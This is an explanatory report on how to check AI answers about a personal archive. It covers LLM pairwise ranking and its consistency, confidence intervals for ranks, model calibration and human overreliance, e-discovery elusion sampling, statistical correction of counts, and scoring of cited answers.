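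Duplicates can also reverse the order, even when the search finds everything. If ten of Ben's meals left both an email and a calendar entry, and the system fails to merge them, it counts 30 meals with Ben instead of 20, which puts him ahead of Ana with 26. Missed records and duplicates often favour the same person, because a friend who sends formal invitations leaves more records, and those records are easier to find.

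### Rankings that need a criterion

The question "With whom did I eat most?" has a right answer once the user has defined its terms, but somebody must decide what makes a project important before "What were my most important projects?" can have one.

Suppose the user renovated a kitchen, studied for a professional exam and organised a family reunion. The kitchen cost the most money, the exam took the most hours, and the reunion produced the most messages, so any of them could reasonably rank first. If a system returns a numbered list without stating its criterion, the user can't tell whether the exam came third because it mattered less or because studying produces few emails.

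If the criterion is money, hours or messages, the system can add up the figures and sort them with ordinary code. The ranking can then contain the same errors as the count of meals, but the user can check it. Other criteria, such as which project would have caused the most trouble if it had failed, require judgement, so a language model has to compare the projects.

### Ranking by comparing pairs

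A model can score each item separately, sort a whole list in one go, or compare two items at a time. The top-k operator in LOTUS, the system of semantic operators, compares pairs. Despite its name, it differs from top-k retrieval, since it can rank by any criterion that the user can put into words. It works in rounds:

1. The system picks one item as a pivot.
2. The model compares every other item with the pivot, one pair per call, and decides which of the two ranks higher.
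3. If more than k items beat the pivot, the system discards the rest and repeats the process among the winners. If fewer do, it keeps the winners and fills the remaining places from the others.
4. It continues until it has the best k items in order.

*Semantic Operators* reports a test in which Llama 3 70B (2024) ranked 200 invented research abstracts by the accuracy figure each one reported. The measure was nDCG@10, which equals 1 when the ten best items are at the top in the right order. LOTUS scored 0.92, another system that ranked whole lists scored 0.25, and scoring each abstract separately gave 0.09. Comparing all 19,900 pairs did no better than the pivot method, which needed about 450 comparisons.

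This task was clearer than most questions about importance because its criterion was a number printed in the text. A program could have extracted and sorted the numbers. LOTUS's definition of the operator also assumes that the model's judgements fit one consistent order. When they don't, the pivot method can permanently drop an item that wrongly loses to the pivot. An archive's owner can usually avoid this method by comparing every pair. A year with 12 projects has only 66 pairs, so comparing each pair in both orders takes 132 calls.

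### Order effects

Showing each pair in both orders is worthwhile because a model's verdict can depend on which item comes first. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) tested six models on school texts, ranked by how easy they are to understand, and on student essays, ranked by quality. People had already rated both sets, so the researchers knew which pairs were close. The table shows how often two of the models gave the same verdict in both orders. The last column gives the correlation between the model's final ranking and the human one, where 1 is perfect agreement.

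| Model and task | All pairs | Closest quarter | Furthest quarter | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, school texts | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, essays | 73% | 62% | 84% | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 4B, school texts | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B, essays | 34% | 19% | 53% | 0.67 |

The direction of the bias is hard to predict. When GPT-5.4-mini gave inconsistent verdicts, it favoured the text shown first 97% of the time on the school texts and the text shown second 97% of the time on the essays.

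Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, changed its mind about most pairs but still produced a tolerable ranking. Brocai and Becker explain this with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into a ranking. It gives each item i a strength θ(i), and the probability that i beats j is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ(i) − θ(j))).

When two items have a gap in strength of 0.2, the stronger one wins 55% of the time, so a changed verdict is unsurprising and does little harm to the overall ranking. With a gap of 3, the stronger item should win 95% of the time, so a changed verdict is probably a mistake. Across the 12 combinations of model and task, consistency on the pairs with the largest gaps correlated strongly with the accuracy of the final ranking (0.90). The correlation for consistency on all pairs was weaker (0.56) and not statistically significant.

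This is reassuring for someone who wants to sort 200 essays roughly from best to worst, but less so for someone who asks which project ranks first, because the top two may well be close. If the model picks the kitchen when the two projects are shown in one order and the exam when they are swapped, the system should report a tie.

### Cycles and changes between runs

A model can also contradict itself across three items by ranking the kitchen above the exam, the exam above the reunion and the reunion above the kitchen. No ranking can agree with all three verdicts. Brocai and Becker, who counted a changed verdict as a tie, found almost no such cycles, but they found many cases in which A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. These cases are consistent, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

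Cycles did occur in *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), where three open models chose which of two households should get housing help first, or which of two emergency patients was more urgent. The models had to pick a winner each time, which probably turned some near-ties into cycles. They were also small, and the question was partly a matter of opinion. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) cites research linking both smaller models and subjective tasks to more inconsistency of this kind.

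Pokharel and colleagues measure cycles with the coefficient of consistency,

ζ = 1 − T / T_max,

where T is the number of cycles of three and T_max is the most that could occur with that number of items. Say a model compares five projects in pairs, and they win 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 of their comparisons. The last three must have beaten each other in a circle. The most cycles that five items can form is five, so ζ is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. The single number conceals something useful, which is that the top two places are clear and only the bottom three are in doubt. *BlitzRank* (2026) describes a method that uses this information by placing items in a cycle together in one tier, where other methods average the conflict away.

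Pokharel and colleagues measure changes between runs with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If a second run swaps only the top two of the five projects, nine of the ten pairs keep their order, so τ is 0.8. The answer to "which was most important?" has changed, even though a τ of 0.8 suggests good agreement.

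The model with the fewest cycles may not give the most stable rankings. Llama 3 8B had the fewest cycles on all four datasets, while Qwen2.5 7B gave the most stable rankings on all four but had the most cycles on three. All the models were small and dated from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the difference between the two measures remains.

Neither measure can detect a bias that is the same every time. If a system reads the same incomplete records on each run, it will put Ben above Ana every time, with no cycles and perfect agreement.

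### Intervals for ranks

If a system has counted every meal correctly, a count of 26 certainly ranks above a count of 20. When the counts are estimates, for example from a sample of the records, the ranks are uncertain too. The economists Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm developed a method that expresses this uncertainty as a range of possible ranks. *csranks* (2024), which presents software for the method, describes three kinds of result: a range for one item's rank, ranges for all the ranks at once, and a list of the items that could be among the best few.

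The method starts from the differences between items. It computes a confidence interval for every difference, wide enough that all the intervals are likely to be right together. If the interval for Ana's count minus Dan's is entirely above zero, Ana clearly ranks above Dan. If it includes zero, the data don't settle their order. Among N friends, a friend's possible ranks then run from

1 + (number clearly above) to N − (number clearly below).

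In the invented example below, each difference has a margin of 8 meals either way.

| Friend | Estimated meals | Clearly above | Clearly below | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 26 | nobody | Eva, Dan | 1–3 |
| Ben | 20 | nobody | Dan | 1–4 |
| Carla | 19 | nobody | Dan | 1–4 |
| Eva | 13 | Ana | Dan | 2–4 |
| Dan | 3 | everybody else | nobody | 5 |

A fair answer is that Ana, Ben or Carla could be first and that Dan is last of the five. The friends don't divide neatly into tiers, because Eva is clearly behind Ana but not clearly behind Ben. A system that shows tiers could put Ana, Ben, Carla and Eva in the top tier and add that Ana ranks above Eva.

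A simple way to estimate a ranking's uncertainty is to draw many random samples from the records, rank the friends in each, and report the range that covers 95% of the results. *Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors* (2022) warns that these ranges are too narrow when items are tied or nearly tied, which makes the ranking look more certain than it is.

Intervals based on large-sample approximations can also be unreliable for small counts. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) solves this problem for data in which each observation belongs to exactly one category, such as voters who each name one party. Restaurant visits fit this description, but meals with friends don't quite, because Ana and Ben may come to the same dinner. For rankings by judgement, *Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons* (2022) uses data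 on which item won each comparison to estimate the items' scores, and derives similar ranges from those scores.

None of these intervals corrects for uneven recall. Suppose a system treats the 16 meals with Ana and 19 with Ben that it found as a sample of the user's habits. An ordinary 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 more meals with Ana to 15 more with Ben, so the system would rightly report no clear order. Over twenty years at the same rates, it would find about 312 meals with Ana and 380 with Ben. The interval would then run from 16 to 120 more meals with Ben, so the extra data would lead the system to report the wrong order with confidence.

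A ranking is therefore more useful if it comes with the number of missing records that would change it. If the records show 19 meals with the top-ranked person and 16 with Ana, four unrecorded meals with Ana would put her first. A user who knows that Ana makes her plans by chat can judge how likely it is that four meals are missing.

### Whether models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

A user could instead ask the model how sure it is. The reply is useful if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

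ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been in a particular place. They used the Brier score, which averages (p − y)² over all the questions, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.81, and a right one only 0.01. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875.

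Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Flash-Lite was among the most recent Google models in the test, so a newer model isn't necessarily better calibrated.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) ran a test closer to searching an archive. Agents searched a folder of invented financial documents, most of them irrelevant to the question, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for two of the six models.

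| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90–100 | 81 | 94 | 89% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80–89 | 26 | 85 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60–79 | 5 | 72 | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Below 60 | 6 | 43 | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90–100 | 118 | 98 | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Below 90 | 5 | 82 | 20% |

A low confidence figure from either model was a reason to doubt the answer, but GPT-5.6 Sol rarely gave one, and 22 of its 26 wrong answers had a confidence of 90 or more. Across all six models, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more. The automatic grader had marked some right answers wrong, for example because the date format differed, and a provisional correction lowered the 72% to about 50%. The test had only 41 questions, each asked three times, so small differences between models mean little. Another caveat is that Sánchez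 works for a company.

Calibration on such questions may not carry over to rankings. A model that has read 19 records of meals with Ben and 16 with Ana has good reason to be confident that Ben appears more often in those records. Unless it also considers what the search missed, that confidence doesn't extend to the whole year, which is what the user wants to know about.

### How readers respond to confident wording

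Readers don't seem to discount confident wording enough to make up for this. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual people the opening words of a model's answer to a hard geography question and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. They chose to rely on strongly worded answers about 65% of the time. In a separate test of GPT-4o (2024), about 15% of strongly worded answers were wrong. Hedges made people more cautious, but less so in Japanese than in English, perhaps because Japanese speakers routinely hedge more.

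Length has a similar effect. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that longer explanations from older models made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. A ranking with a paragraph about each friend may therefore seem more reliable than a bare list based on the same counts. People were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's internal probabilities, with phrases such as "I am not sure" for the least certain answers.

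Hedges help only if they appear in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 210 people judged an AI's moves in a puzzle that they could not see. With the AI's usual messages, they accepted 78% of its wrong moves. When the messages described the chosen piece precisely and added a hedge to wrong moves, they accepted only 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones. But the researchers knew which moves were wrong when they placed those hedges. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty were poorly targeted and could do more harm than good. By the same logic, a warning under every ranking that "results may be incomplete" wouldn't help anyone spot the one that wrongly places Ben above Ana.

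People can learn to correct for an overconfident system if they find out when it was wrong. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) reports an experiment in which people used only a simulated AI's stated confidence to judge whether it was right, and got feedback after each of 50 rounds. When the AI was overconfident, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. The owner of an archive rarely gets such feedback, because few people keep a separate count, of dinners for example, to check the answer against.

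People may also be less willing to leave a question open when an AI answer is available. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that, among people free to withhold an answer, those who could ask an AI for advice withheld one much less often than those who couldn't. Someone who would otherwise have said "Ana or Ben, I'm not sure" may therefore accept whichever name the system puts first. If the system shows the two as tied, with 19 and 16 recorded meals and a note that it may have missed plans made by chat, it is natural to leave the question open.

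## How can sampling check a count or show what was missed?

An archive's owner can find wrongly counted records by opening the ones behind the count, but to estimate how many were missed, the owner has to read some of the records that the system left out. A random sample of these is enough for a rough estimate. Reading it may take hours, so it is worth first doing some quicker checks that can expose a badly wrong count within minutes.

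### Quick checks

The owner can ask for the list behind the number, with a date, the people present and a link for each meal. Ordinary code can confirm that the list is as long as the reported count, that every date falls in the right year and that no record appears twice. By reading the list, the owner can also spot client dinners that don't belong and meals that the system counted twice. If the system can't produce a list, it may never have counted anything. But the owner will notice that a meal is missing from the list only if they remember it.

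Planted records can show whether the system misses things. The owner copies the archive, adds 20 invented records of meals with friends, asks the usual question and checks how many of the 20 appear in the resulting list. If 18 appear, the estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% interval from 68% to 99%. DRBench measures recall on company files in much the same way. Planting also reveals broken connections, since a system that finds none of the planted chat messages probably isn't reading the chats. To test whether the system counts too many meals, the owner can plant two records of the same meal or a record of a cancelled dinner.

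The result applies only to records that resemble the planted ones. Somebody who plants "Dinner with Zoe, 7pm" twenty times will learn only how well the system finds easy records. Copying the wording of real messages and changing the names and dates gives a better test. Dinners that the owner knows about from a paper diary can also be used to test the system, though the dinners people write down may leave more records than others.

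The owner can also ask the question again in different words. If "How often did I eat with friends?" gives 187 and "Count my meals with friends" gives 231, at least one answer is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the count is right, because both answers can contain the same mistakes.

An estimated count can be stable and still wrong. *SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates counts from a random sample of records. Estimates repeated with ten different samples typically varied by about 8%, but in the larger main study, the typical estimate was about 29% away from the count that a stronger model produced. Users wouldn't see even the 8% variation, because the system deliberately reuses the same sample when somebody repeats a query.

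### Sampling the rejected records

Lawyers have a well-established test for missing records, which is to review a sample of the documents that a search left out. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents from collections that may be far too large to read. *An Uncommon Task* (2022) recounts how the organisers of the Legal Track, a research programme that compared automated methods for this work, worried that all the competing teams might be overlooking the same documents. The organisers couldn't review the whole "discard pile", so they reviewed a sample of it.

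Courts now order similar checks, called elusion tests. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. The law firm Sidley describes a dispute over a neck-worn cooling fan in which the plaintiff had to redo part of its production and carry out an elusion test. The sample came from documents that matched no search term and documents that reviewers had rejected.

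The same test works on the example archive. The filter described earlier accepts 504 of the 12,000 records and rejects 11,496.

1. The owner reads the 504 accepted records and confirms that 270 mention a meal with a friend.
2. A program draws 1,000 of the rejected records at random, and the owner reads those too.
3. Suppose three of them mention a meal with a friend. Scaling up gives 3/1,000 × 11,496, or about 34 missed records.
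4. Chance could easily have produced two or five instead of three. A 95% interval for the true share runs from about 0.06% to 0.87%, which means between 7 and 100 missed records.
5. With 270 confirmed records, recall therefore lies between 270/370 and 270/277, or about 73% and 97%.

The filter missed 30 records, so its recall is 90%, and the interval includes the right answer. The interval is wide because it is based on three records. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that vendors and commentators have "grossly exaggerated" how accurately sampling can estimate recall and precision.

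A sample with no relevant records doesn't prove that nothing is missing. If a share r of the rejected records is relevant, the chance that 1,000 random draws include none is about (1 − r)^1000. This falls to 5% when r is 0.3%, so up to 34 records could still be missing. In the example, where 30 are missing, about one sample in fifteen would contain none of them.

A clean sample is less reliable evidence if the owner keeps testing until one appears. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes reviewers who search further and draw another sample until one passes. They are more likely to stop when chance has made the result look better than it is. If the owner drew up to ten samples without improving the search, the chance of at least one clean sample would be nearly 50%.

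A low elusion rate can also make a filter look better than it is. The example filter's rate is 0.26%, but a useless filter that rejected every record would have a rate of only 2.5%, because few records are relevant. The rate means little until somebody converts it to recall, which requires checking the accepted records too. ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, warns that sampling only the rejected documents can overestimate recall. If the owner assumed that all 504 accepted records were relevant, the example's recall estimate would be 94% instead of 89%.

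### How many records to read

Early legal reviews often used a sample of 2,399 documents, which is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* calls this "an odd fixation" on that number. If 30 relevant records were missing among 11,496, a sample of 2,399 would usually estimate the number missing to within about 20, because the margin shrinks when relevant records are this rare. A margin of two percentage points would be 230 records, which is too wide to be useful when only 30 are missing.

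The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* sets larger default sample sizes in its September 2023 guidelines. To check a set of search terms, reviewers read 400 of the documents that matched the terms and 6,000 of those that didn't. In the example archive, 6,000 is more than half of the rejected records. According to the guidelines, when relevant documents are extremely rare, it may be that no sample of a practical size gives a useful margin.

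Selecting by date first makes the relevant records less rare. Of the year's 2,400 records, the filter rejects 2,088, including 30 that are relevant. A random sample of 1,000 from the 2,088 should include about 14 of those 30, and the resulting estimate of the total missed would usually be within about 11 of the true number. That puts recall between roughly 87% and 93%, which is about as precise as an estimate from a sample of 6,000 across the whole archive. At ten seconds a record, reading 1,000 takes nearly three hours.

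The sample has to come from everything the answer left out. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* points out that recall describes the whole effort, although some people want to test only the final automated step and not the keyword search before it. Selecting by date, with a few weeks' margin, should lose few relevant records, but a keyword search can lose many, so the sample should include the records it removed. Records in an account the system can't access will be missing from the sample too, so the test can't detect them.

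The person reading the sample can also introduce errors, because someone who knows that the system rejected a record may be inclined to agree. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) stresses that recall estimates are valid only with independent judgements, and proposes that reviewers assess documents blind. The owner can imitate this by mixing some unmarked accepted records into the sample. If a language model reads the sample instead, the test measures only how far one model agrees with another.

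Many meals left several records, so the owner should also check whether each relevant record in the sample belongs to a meal already on the list.

How much recall is enough depends on the question, and the legal profession has no fixed standard. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) cites a case against Uber in which the court required the parties to disclose recall but declined to set a minimum.

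### Correcting a count for known error rates

If the filter's error rates are known, arithmetic can correct the total without finding the missing records. Let π be the true share of relevant records, r the filter's recall and f the share of irrelevant records that it wrongly accepts. The filter then accepts a share

q = rπ + f(1 − π)

of all records. Solving for π gives

π = (q − f) / (r − f).

In the example, q is 504/12,000, or 0.042. With r = 0.90 and f = 0.02, the result is 0.022/0.88 = 0.025, or 300 of the 12,000 records, which is the correct number.

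The correction fails badly if the rates are wrong. The table shows the result for the same 504 accepted records under different assumptions.

| Assumed recall | Assumed share of irrelevant records accepted | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 300 |
| 80% | 2% | 338 |
| 90% | 1% | 431 |
| 90% | 3% | 166 |
| 90% | 4% | 28 |

An error of one percentage point in f, the share of irrelevant records that the filter accepts, changes the corrected count much more than an error of ten points in recall, because the archive has so many irrelevant records. f is also hard to measure precisely. If the owner checks 500 irrelevant records and finds that the filter accepted 10, the 95% interval for f is about 1.0% to 3.6%, so the corrected count could be anywhere from about 80 to 430.

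Using error rates from another archive is even riskier. Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues tried this correction with rates measured on other organisations' data. For conditions met by fewer than 1% of records, every corrected count was zero. For conditions met by 1–5%, which includes the example's 2.5%, the corrected counts added up to half the true total. For conditions met by more than 5%, the totals were within 8% of the truth.

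Selecting by date helps here too. The filter accepts 312 of the year's 2,400 records. Assuming f is 1% or 3% instead of 2% now gives a corrected total of 324 or 276, which is close enough for most purposes. But the correction changes only the total. The list still includes wrong records and omits right ones, so the correction can't show whether Ana or Ben came to more dinners.

### Combining model labels with human ones

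Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, measures a model's errors on the archive in question. A model labels every record 1 (relevant) or 0, and a person labels a random sample. The estimated share of relevant records is

(average model label over all records) + (average of human label minus model label over the sample).

The second term measures how far off the model is and in which direction. Suppose the owner reads 1,000 of the 12,000 records. The filter accepted 42 of these, but the owner rejects 20 of the 42 and finds 3 others that the filter missed. The average difference is (3 − 20)/1,000, or −0.017. Adding this to the filter's 0.042 gives 0.025, or 300 of the 12,000 records.

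Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues note that the method's interval remains valid however poor the model is, though a poor model makes it wider. This assumes that the sample is random and that the person's judgments are treated as the truth.

In the example archive, however, the model's labels barely reduce the uncertainty. The estimate that uses them has a 95% margin of error of about 107 records either way. If the owner ignored the labels and scaled up the 25 relevant records in the sample, the margin would be 111. The model mislabels 23 records in the sample, almost as many as there are relevant records, so correcting for its mistakes is about as uncertain as estimating the count without it.

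On the year's 2,400 records, the same filter is much more useful. A sample of 1,000 gives a margin of about 20 records with the model's labels and 38 without them. The method is therefore useful when the model makes far fewer mistakes than there are relevant records.

### Rare records and stratified sampling

Stratified sampling divides the records into groups, called strata, and samples each one separately. The legal test is a simple version in which the owner reads every accepted record and only some of the rejected ones. In the example, it gives a range of 277 to 370 relevant records, while prediction-powered inference gives 193 to 407. The narrower range requires reading 1,504 records instead of 1,000.

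A standard rule, called Neyman allocation, sets the sample from each stratum in proportion to

N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)),

where N_h is the number of records in the stratum and p_h the share that is relevant. Large strata and mixed ones get more of the reading. Suppose that 1,496 of the rejected records are chats with friends and contain 24 of the 30 missing records, and that the other 10,000 contain 6. A simple random sample of 1,000 gives an estimate with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 18 records. Reading 500 from each group, close to what the rule recommends, reduces it to about 13.

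Grouping texts before sampling them saves more time when the groups match what the user is counting. Hui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Online Aggregation for Unstructured Text Analytics*, grouped texts by similarity and estimated the share in each category. On news articles, fixed groups reduced the time needed for a 5% margin from 39% of a full run to 15%. On film reviews classified by sentiment, fixed groups were no better than random sampling, probably because reviews of similar films can be friendly or hostile. Adjusting the groups as labels came in reduced the time to 11% for the news and 14% for the reviews.

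When relevant records are extremely rare, even a large sample may contain none. *PROBE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of matching airlines to pictures of their logos, where only 5 of 230,400 possible pairs are correct. A random tenth of the pairs has a 59% chance of missing all five. Neyman allocation doesn't solve this, because if the first few records read from a stratum are all irrelevant, its estimated share of relevant records (p_h) is 0 and no more of its records are read.

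Their system starts with a random sample. If matches might still be rare after that, it looks mainly among the highest-scoring candidates and near any matches it has found, but draws a quarter of each batch at random from the whole collection. With a strong model labelling a tenth of the candidates at the start, the system reached an average F1 score of 0.76. Having the strong model read everything scored 0.80 but took almost five times as long.

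Zhao and colleagues estimate probabilities from a separate random sample, because records from a targeted search are unrepresentative. For the same reason, an owner who searches for "thanks for last night" and finds four missing dinners can add them to the list, but can't use them to estimate how many others are missing. Sampling is a poor way to answer "Have I ever" questions. If only one record in 12,000 holds the answer, a random sample of 1,000 has a one in twelve chance of including it.

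### Systems that report error bounds

Some systems use their most expensive model on only part of the data and state how much accuracy they may lose as a result. LOTUS, the system in *Semantic Operators*, has a small model score every record. It then compares the small model with a large one on a sample to set two thresholds. Records that score above the upper threshold pass, those below the lower one fail, and the large model judges the rest. By default, the system aims for 90% recall and 90% precision and allows a 20% chance of missing these targets.

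LOTUS calculates its thresholds with an approximation that is reliable only for large samples. Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, show that this can lead to missed targets. When they placed 100 relevant items where the small model's scores made them hard to find, the method that LOTUS builds on missed its recall target in more than 75% of runs, although the permitted rate was 10%. Their system, BARGAIN, uses a stricter statistical test and takes its samples where they help most in setting the threshold.

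OLLA, by Hui and colleagues, shows a running answer and an interval that narrows as the model reads, so the user can stop early. SignalCount is even faster. It counts exactly how many records meet the ordinary conditions, such as a date range, and uses a small classifier to score up to 1,000 of them. A table built from a larger model's past classifications converts each score into a probability. The estimated count is the average probability times the number of records that meet the ordinary conditions.

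| System | What the bound is relative to | Test data | Accuracy | Cost or time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOTUS | Llama 3 70B (2024) judging every record | 1,000 factual claims | 91.0% right, against 91.2% for the large model alone | 190 seconds instead of 329 |
| BARGAIN | GPT-4o (2024) judging every record | Four collections of about 1,000 texts | Met its target of 90% agreement with GPT-4o | 11–59% fewer calls to GPT-4o |
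| OLLA | The same model's labels for all the texts | Collections of 10,000 to 20,000 texts | Reached a 5% margin | 3–61% of the time for a full run |
| SignalCount | A larger model's verdicts | 2,119 counts over customer records | 90% intervals contained the larger model's count 92% of the time | For 10,000 records, full judging costs 21 times as much |

None of these bounds is measured against the truth. If LOTUS used the example filter as its large model, a guarantee of 90% recall would mean keeping at least 454 of the 504 records that the filter accepts. If it lost the other 50 and they all described real meals, its recall against the truth would be 73%.

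OLLA's interval has the same limitation. It covers only the chance error from reading part of the data, so with the example filter it would narrow around 504 relevant records instead of 300. Hui and colleagues compared two results with known answers, and the error fell to 1% after less than 4% of the full running time. But those results were averages of artificial "likes" and views added to news articles. If these numbers were unrelated to an article's subject, putting an article in the wrong category would hardly change the average. The models labeled between 84% and 95% of texts correctly.

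SignalCount's intervals contain the larger model's count about as often as they should, but they are wide. The typical interval is 1.59 times as wide as that count, so for 300 records it might run from 150 to more than 600. Estimates were also about 15% too high overall. Scoring 1,000 records instead of 500 hardly changed the typical error, because most of the error came from applying one conversion table to many different questions. Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues, who work for the company that runs the system, did not test whether the larger model agrees with people.

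Guarantees are hardest to provide when relevant records are rare. If only 2.5% of records are relevant, a guarantee of 90% agreement with the truth is uninformative, because a system that rejects every record agrees 97.5% of the time. Zeighami and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of methods, any method that guarantees recall on every possible collection must have low precision on collections with few relevant records. One of their collections resembles the example archive, with 11,165 texts, about 2% of them relevant. With 400 expert labels and a strict guarantee of 90% recall, BARGAIN had a precision of 2.5% on this collection, so it returned almost every text.

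A relaxed version raised precision to 28% and still met its recall target on that collection. However, it can ignore relevant records whose scores fall in a range where relevant records are very rare. In a personal archive, these could include a message such as "same place at eight?", which the small model would probably score low. The mathematics would also work if the owner, rather than a large model, supplied the 400 labels. The guarantee would then apply to the records the owner judges relevant, but the relaxed version could still drop that message.

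## How are written answers scored, and do the scores carry over to a real archive?

Unlike a count, which has one right value, a written answer can be partly right, badly sourced and incomplete all at once. Researchers therefore separately check its claims against the records, check whether its citations support its sentences, and count how many of the necessary facts it contains. An answer can score well on one measure and badly on another.

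### Three scores for one answer

Suppose the user asks, "Which meals did I have with friends in March?" The example archive describes five: three dinners with Ana, a dinner with Ben and a lunch with Dan. A system replies with three sentences:

1. "You had dinner with Ana at a Thai restaurant on 3 March, and she paid." The link leads to a calendar entry with the date and the restaurant.
2. "Ben cooked you a curry on 10 March." The link leads to an email from Ben about that evening.
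3. "You had lunch with Carla on 17 March." There is no link, and Carla had in fact cancelled by chat message.

A model judge splits the answer into separate claims and looks for each one in the records. The sentence about Ana contains three claims (the dinner, the restaurant and who paid), and the other two sentences contain one each. A chat message confirms that Ana paid, so the records support four of the five claims, or 80%. The score depends a little on how the judge splits the answer. If "Ben cooked" and "it was a curry" count as two claims, the score becomes five out of six, or 83%.

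A citation check compares each sentence only with the record it links to. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes the version used at TREC, a long-running series of public tests of search systems. A citation earns 1 point if it supports the whole sentence, 0.5 if it supports part of it and 0 if it supports none. The calendar entry doesn't show who paid, so it earns 0.5, and Ben's email earns 1. Dividing the 1.5 points by the two citations gives a citation precision of 75%. Dividing them by the three sentences gives a citation recall of 50%, which is lower because the sentence about Carla has no citation. Citation recall measures support for the sentences in the answer, not how many of the archive's relevant records were found.

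To measure coverage, somebody lists the facts a good answer must contain, and the judge then looks for each one in the answer. Here the list is the five meals. The answer includes two, so its coverage is 40%.

The table shows what happens if the system gives only the sentence about Ben.

| Answer | Claims supported | Citation precision | Citation recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three sentences | 80% | 75% | 50% | 40% |
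| Only the sentence about Ben | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The shorter answer gets perfect scores for its claims and citations although it leaves out four of the five meals, because both checks apply only to sentences in the answer. Coverage is measured against the list, so it detects the missing meals but not the false lunch with Carla, which isn't on the list.

### Making the list of facts

A coverage score is only as good as its list. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, had GPT-4o (2024) write the lists for TREC questions about web pages:

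1. The model reads the relevant passages in turn and keeps updating a list of up to 30 short facts.
2. It labels each fact as vital or merely useful, and the system keeps the 20 most important.
3. The model reads each answer and decides whether it contains each fact fully, partly or not at all.
4. The main score is the number of vital facts that the answer fully contains, divided by the number of vital facts on the list.

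TREC's assessors took about two and a half hours per question to make such a list by hand, and about one hour to edit a model's draft. As in AggBench, the list can have gaps where nobody recognised a relevant passage. The limit of 20 facts also makes the method unsuitable for an answer that should list 200 meals. It would be better to check that answer against a complete list of the meals.

Counting subtopics can make an answer look more complete than it is. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how assessors also grouped the facts by subtopic and counted a subtopic as covered if the answer fully contained one of its facts. The best system that people scored included 39% of the vital facts but covered 70% of the subtopics. If the meals in March were grouped by friend, the sample answer would cover two of the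 three friends but miss three of the five meals.

### How well model judges agree with people

Reading every answer by hand is slow, so most published scores come from model judges. Researchers usually check these judges by having people make some of the same decisions and measuring how often the two agree. The table includes *DRBench*, the test with facts planted in company files, and two tests that involve personalisation. *Conversational Gold* (2025) covers conversational search, and *iPrefBench* (2026) covers agents that operate a phone according to its user's preferences.

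| Test | What the judge decided | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues (2025) | Whether a citation supports a sentence fully, partly or not at all | 56% | – |
| *DRBench* (2025) | Whether a fact appears in a report | 91% | 0.68 |
| *Conversational Gold* (2025) | Whether a fact appears in an answer | 90% | 0.61 |
| *iPrefBench* (2026) | Whether an agent met a criterion | 96% | 0.89 |

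Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If p is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected by chance,

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c).

The two figures published for *DRBench* imply that chance agreement, c, is about 73%. It is this high when one verdict is much more common than the other, so 91% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, though still well above chance.

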